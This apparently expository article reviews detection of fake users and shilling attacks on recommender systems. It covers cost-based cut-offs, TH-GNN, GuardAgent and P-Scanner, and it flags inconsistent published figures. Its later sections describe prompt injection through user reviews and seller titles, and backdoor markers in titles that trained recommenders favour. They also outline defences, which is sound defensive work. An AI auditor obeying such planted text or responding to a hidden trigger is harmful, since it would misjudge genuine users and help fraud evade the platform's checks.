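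The test data contained 2,305 accounts, going by the published percentages, and 116 of them were fraudulent. When Guéneau and colleagues allowed 40% of flagged accounts to be genuine, the system caught 24 frauds on average, or 20%. With a 10% limit, it caught about one. These results are modest, but the paper cites estimates that 95% to 98% of the alerts from banks' older rule-based systems are false.

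The low cut-off's result looks much better partly because its error limit was loose. It correctly dismissed 97% of the genuine accounts, with up to 3% errors allowed among the accounts it dismissed. But only 5% of all accounts were fraudulent, so dismissing every account would give an error rate of just 5%. If the system used its full 3% allowance, it dismissed about 65 of the 116 frauds.

Guéneau and colleagues don't say what happens to accounts between the two cut-offs. Sending them to a human reviewer is the obvious choice, and we can roughly estimate the work involved from the published averages. In the table, the high cut-off is set using the 40% limit, at which the system flags about 39 accounts, and errors are assumed to reach the permitted level at both cut-offs.

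| Errors allowed among dismissed accounts | Dismissed | Frauds dismissed | Between the cut-offs | Frauds between the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,184 | 65 | 82 | 27 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 12 | 1,066 | 80 |

The looser limit would leave reviewers very little to do, but it would clear more than half of the frauds before review. The stricter limit would send most of those frauds to reviewers, who would then have to read nearly half of all accounts.

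The cost rule can help with this choice too. Suppose a review costs $R$ and the reviewer is always right. Passing a user costs $pC_M$ on average, and banning one without review costs $(1-p)C_F$. A review is the cheapest option when it costs less than either, which means when

$$\frac{R}{C_M}<p<1-\frac{R}{C_F}.$$

If a false alarm counts as 1, a miss as 3 and a review as 0.4, the two cut-offs for the invented users are 13% and 60%. The platform should then ban users with a score of 1 (71% fake), review those with a score of 2 (27% fake) and pass the rest. The total is 124, made up of 20 for false alarms, 44 for 110 reviews and 60 for missed fakes, compared with 160 for the best single cut-off. A lower weight for reviews widens the range between the two cut-offs, and at 0.1 it would be worth reviewing everyone with a score of 1 as well. Above 0.75, the range disappears and a single cut-off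 at 25% is best.

There is a good case for requiring human review before any ban while the auditor's scores remain uncalibrated, even though reviewers make mistakes and may agree too readily with the auditor's explanation if they see it first. Tan and colleagues warn against fully automatic blocking, and Gabani suggests that anyone deploying such a system should state which outputs trigger an automatic action, which go to a person and which lead to no action.

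Whether review is affordable depends on what the reviewer examines. In the payment system that Srivastava and Paul studied, the median payment was $0.007, so a review that costs $1 would cost 143 times as much as the median payment. Running their detectors on the test traffic would have cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. They conclude that at this scale a person can't review individual payments, only agents that have accumulated enough suspicion to justify the expense. An auditor that reads a user's whole history already works this way, since one review covers everything the user has done.

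## Histories written by language models, and text planted in them

A cut-off works only if fake users tend to get lower genuineness scores than real ones. For an auditor that reads item titles, this depends on fake histories containing items that don't belong together. Li and colleagues tested SemanticShield against eight attacks, none of which used a language model to invent a believable person and write a matching history.

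A consistent persona removes much of the evidence such an auditor needs. Suppose the invented fan of *Harbour of Glass* had rated seven other quiet dramas instead of seven famous films. The five stars for *Harbour of Glass* would then look like part of that person's taste. With $h$ for the history and $b$ for the base rate, the odds that the user is fake are

$$\frac{P(\text{fake}\mid h)}{P(\text{genuine}\mid h)}=\frac{P(h\mid\text{fake})}{P(h\mid\text{genuine})}\times\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

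If fake histories were exactly as varied and typical as real ones, the first fraction on the right would be 1 for every history. The auditor could then do no better than the base rate, and its AUROC would be 0.5 however capable the model was. In practice, fake histories differ from real ones, if only because each must include the promoted item, but the differences may give the auditor little evidence.

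*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that two existing detectors did worse on profiles written by language-model agents than on those from any older attack tested. The closest evidence on prompted models concerns single reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), seven models judged whether reviews were "real" or "fake" and stated their confidence. Of the reviews, 25 were real Amazon reviews and 25 were written by OpenAI's o1. The models, including o1, did about as badly as 288 people, who were right 50.8% of the time. The models also tended to call reviews real, so an auditor with the same bias would miss many fakes. Passing doubtful cases to a human reviewer would not help much if the reviewer saw only the text.

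Fifty reviews is a small sample, and newer models may do better. The test was also about who wrote the review, not whether the customer was genuine. The two can differ, since a real buyer may use a language model to tidy up a review and a paid reviewer may write without one.

### What one history cannot show

*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out that studying accounts one at a time can hide coordination that comparing them would reveal. Researchers usually compare the links and hashtags that accounts share, their patterns of activity and when they are active. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) adds identical wording to that list.

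Using the timing of ratings to detect a fake campaign requires more than one user's history. Suppose genuine ratings of *Harbour of Glass* fall evenly over 300 nights, while a campaign's fake users all rate it on one night, equally likely to be any of the 300. The chance that a user rated it on 3 March is 1 in 300 whether the user is genuine or fake, so the date in a single history is no evidence of either. Two genuine users have a 1 in 300 chance of sharing a night, but two fake users from the campaign always share one. A shared date therefore multiplies the odds that both users belong to the campaign, rather than both being genuine, by 300.

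Among twelve genuine raters, there is a 20% chance that at least two share a night by coincidence. People also act together for innocent reasons, for example after a film club's screening. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that not all coordination is manipulation. On the Telegram channels studied in *TeleTwin*, one in ten forwarded messages appeared within about two minutes of the original.

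Attackers can also spread out their activity. If the campaign's fakes chose their nights independently, the factor of 300 would fall to 1. The *TeleTwin* experiment added campaigns written by a language model to real messages from 195 channels. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, dropped its links or staggered its posts. A detector that compared the meaning of messages across languages found loud campaigns but missed quiet ones, and its false alarms were unevenly spread across channels with different political perspectives.

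A platform could still give an auditor some of this evidence, for example by using a program to count how many of an item's other raters were active on the same night and include the count in the prompt. None of the experiments described here tests this.

### TH-GNN: graph, text and timing together

Swarup and colleagues designed TH-GNN to combine evidence within and across accounts. It is a neural network trained on labelled fakes, not a prompted language model. It starts from a graph with timestamped links between users and their reviews, reviews and the items they discuss, and users and the items they rated. The network updates its numerical description of each user, review and item using whatever is linked to it, weighting each link by its type and the time between events.

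TH-GNN then combines the description of a user with summaries of the user's reviews and of the items' text. A separate component uses the time between the user's successive reviews to detect bursts of activity. The model outputs a probability that the user is fake, with a cut-off of 0.5.

The tests used film ratings from ML-1M, book and clothing reviews from Amazon, and business reviews from Yelp. There were five families of attack:

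- Random and Bandwagon are the same simple attacks as in the SemanticShield tests.
- AUSH uses a neural network that learns to imitate real rating profiles.
- GraphAttack optimises its profiles against a stand-in for the recommender.
- Agent4SR is the agent-based method that Gu and colleagues introduced.

The number of fakes was 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the number of genuine users. TH-GNN's F1 averaged 0.825 on the agent-written profiles, compared with 0.716 for a baseline that used only review text. The agent-written profiles were harder to detect than those in the Random attack, on which TH-GNN's F1 was 0.915.

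Swarup and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using the 1% setting. Averaged over all attacks, F1 was 0.872 for the full system, 0.821 without timing and 0.839 without text. Removing the text lowered performance more on agent-written profiles than on AUSH. The agent-written reviews must therefore have differed from genuine ones in some way, although the paper describes these profiles as statistically indistinguishable from real users.

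The importance of timing is less certain. The fakes were simulated, so their dates came from a program rather than from attackers trying to avoid detection. Swarup and colleagues say even the older attacks had a distinctive, flat timeline, and they leave attacks that disguise their timing to future work.

The published figures are also inconsistent with each other. On agent-written profiles, TH-GNN's average detection rate was 83% and its false alarm rate 4.4%, while the text baseline's rates were 75% and 9.6%. The table shows the precision and F1 that these rates imply.

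| Fakes per 100 genuine users | TH-GNN precision | TH-GNN F1 | Text baseline F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 49% | 0.61 | 0.41 |

The reported scores of 0.825 and 0.716 would fit a test in which about a fifth of the users were fake. The evaluation may have used such a sample, but the paper describes a much smaller share of fake users.

For every detector and attack, the false alarm rate is the same on all four datasets to a tenth of a percentage point, and the gap between detection rate and F1 is also identical. Real measurements on such different sites would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the results need independent replication before a platform relies on them.

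### A baseline called SemanticShield

The text baseline in the TH-GNN comparison is called SemanticShield, and Swarup and colleagues cite the paper by Li and colleagues as its source. As mentioned earlier, this baseline only compares users' reviews with an average for genuine users. Its score of 0.716 on agent-written profiles is therefore not a result for a prompted auditor, although the name and citation could easily suggest that it is. The TH-GNN paper's implementation section gives no details of the baselines and mentions no audit prompt, Llama model or score from 1 to 5.

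The original auditor reads item titles and features, not reviews, which matters most on ML-1M because that dataset has no review text. Swarup and colleagues write that SemanticShield does no better than chance on such data, yet the original untrained auditor, with its filters, caught 93% of the fakes on ML-1M using film titles, genres and years. Their own baseline also has an F1 of 0.714 on ML-1M, almost the same as on the datasets with reviews, although it should have had nothing to compare.

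The score of 0.716 therefore doesn't measure how well a zero-shot auditor performs, and none of the studies described here tests one on agent-written histories. A prompted auditor might do better than the baseline because it can reason about how items fit together, or worse because a consistent persona is designed to pass that kind of check.

### Evidence written by the party under audit

An audit prompt combines the platform's instructions with item titles and descriptions written by sellers, and reviews and profiles written by users. The model receives all of this as one text, so it may follow an instruction planted in a review, a problem known as prompt injection. Planted text can also influence a verdict without containing an instruction, for example by making an ordinary product sound exceptional. A detector that uses only counts and dates avoids both problems because it doesn't use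 the text.

The two closest defences, GuardAgent and P-Scanner, look for manipulated text in items and do not judge users. GuardAgent is the main system in the study by Yang and colleagues in which a zero-shot GPT-5 baseline missed most altered product texts. It learns from pairs of original and altered texts. A language model tries to identify the altered text in each pair, and the program stores its mistakes. After three mistakes, GPT-5 compares the texts and the faulty reasoning, then revises a written list of decision rules. GPT-5 judges new texts using the current rules and the three most similar labelled examples.

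The table compares it with that baseline and two others on the same balanced test set. Each cell shows the detection rate and the false alarm rate, in percent.

| | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, instructions only | 32 / 2 | 17 / 0 |
| GPT-5, fixed rules | 75 / 8 | 48 / 0 |
| GPT-5, similar labelled examples | 79 / 5 | 65 / 4 |
| GuardAgent | 88 / 3 | 68 / 1 |

Most of the improvement over instructions alone also appears with similar labelled examples and no revised rules. Revising the rules adds a further 9 points of detection on Amazon and 3 on Yelp, with fewer false alarms. But GuardAgent needs to know which texts are altered, so it isn't zero-shot. With one altered text per hundred originals, its precision would be about 23% on Amazon and 40% on Yelp. (These figures are rough because the published false alarm rates are rounded.)

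GuardAgent also caught every example of an attack it had not seen in training, with almost no false alarms. But that attack used conspicuous formatting and openly promotional claims. GuardAgent did worse when attackers only replaced words with plausible synonyms, so this result may not carry over to subtler attacks.

### P-Scanner and hidden markers

In *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) studied recommenders that have learned from corrupted training data to favour any item whose title contains a secret marker. Their defence, P-Scanner, is a language model fine-tuned to find such markers. A second model generates varied artificial markers to train P-Scanner, and is itself trained to produce more of the kind that P-Scanner gets wrong. P-Scanner removes any item with a suspicious title before the recommender chooses.

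The next table shows how often the recommender chose a marked item. The ranges cover three datasets and two ways of placing the marker.

| Kind of marker | No defence | Warning in the prompt | Paraphrased titles | P-Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual characters | 96–100% | 95–100% | 2–10% | 0–0.1% |
| A single word | 98–100% | 98–99% | 43–86% | 15–52% |
| A short sentence | 98–100% | 96–100% | 13–56% | 0–9% |

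An ordinary word was the hardest marker to find, just as synonyms were the hardest alteration for GuardAgent. Warning the recommender about altered titles hardly helped. This was a hard test, because the recommender had already learned to respond to the marker during training. A warning might be more useful to an auditor without such training.

Ning and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for P-Scanner, but they do report how often, when no title contained a marker, the first recommendation was the item the user chose. In one set of tests on Steam, a games site, the rate was 46.5% without a defence, 42.8% with P-Scanner and 10.7% with an older general-purpose model not trained for the task. If removing other items never makes the recommender less accurate, the untrained model must have removed the item the user chose at least three quarters of the time. The same reasoning gives at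 least 8% for P-Scanner.

The untrained model made the opposite mistake from GPT-5 when GPT-5 was given only instructions. A platform can't predict from the prompt alone whether an untrained scanner will flag too much or too little.

### From suspicious items to suspicious users

If a platform used an item scanner to judge users, false alarms would add up across the items in a history, as they do when several detectors check each user. If a scanner wrongly flagged each title with a probability of 3%, and its mistakes were independent, the chance that a genuine history of 166 films, the average on ML-1M, contained at least one flagged title would be

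$$1-0.97^{166}=0.994.$$

Even at 1%, the figure would be 81%. It makes more sense to check each flagged title once, for the whole site, before auditing any user.

A manipulated title is also weak evidence about the people who bought the item, because the seller wrote it. If the title misleads the auditor, it could affect the score of every buyer, including genuine ones. A review that contains an instruction to the auditor is much stronger evidence against the account that posted it, although someone else may have taken over the account or the user may have copied the text.

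### Keeping the record apart from the instructions

The first precaution is to mark text from users and sellers as data. The prompt can put this text in a separate section and tell the model to treat everything there as evidence, never as instructions. A program should also stop the text from imitating the boundary between that section and the rest of the prompt. Even so, the model can still follow instructions in that text. Yang and colleagues cite evaluations in which existing defences against prompt injection were either not very robust or made the system much less useful.

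Leaving out unnecessary text is more dependable. If the audit concerns which films a user rated, a program can take the titles from the platform's own catalogue and omit the reviews. On sites where sellers write the titles, the platform could replace them with its own short descriptions, though this may also remove useful evidence. When Ning and colleagues paraphrased every title, the recommender became less accurate even with no markers present. On Steam, the share of correct first recommendations fell from 43.9% to 33.4% in one test.

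When reviews are important evidence, the platform can run the audit with and without them. If a user scores 4 with the reviews and 2 without, a person could check whether the reviews contain good evidence or an attempt to influence the auditor. Some genuine users' scores will change too, so the platform should measure how often this happens among users it trusts before treating a change as suspicious.

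Finally, the model that reads untrusted text should only return a score and not be able to ban or clear anyone by itself. This limits what a planted instruction can do, although it could still change the score. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for decisions with serious consequences. Such review helps against planted text only if the reviewer sees the original record as well as the model's explanation, because the text could have influenced both the explanation and the score.
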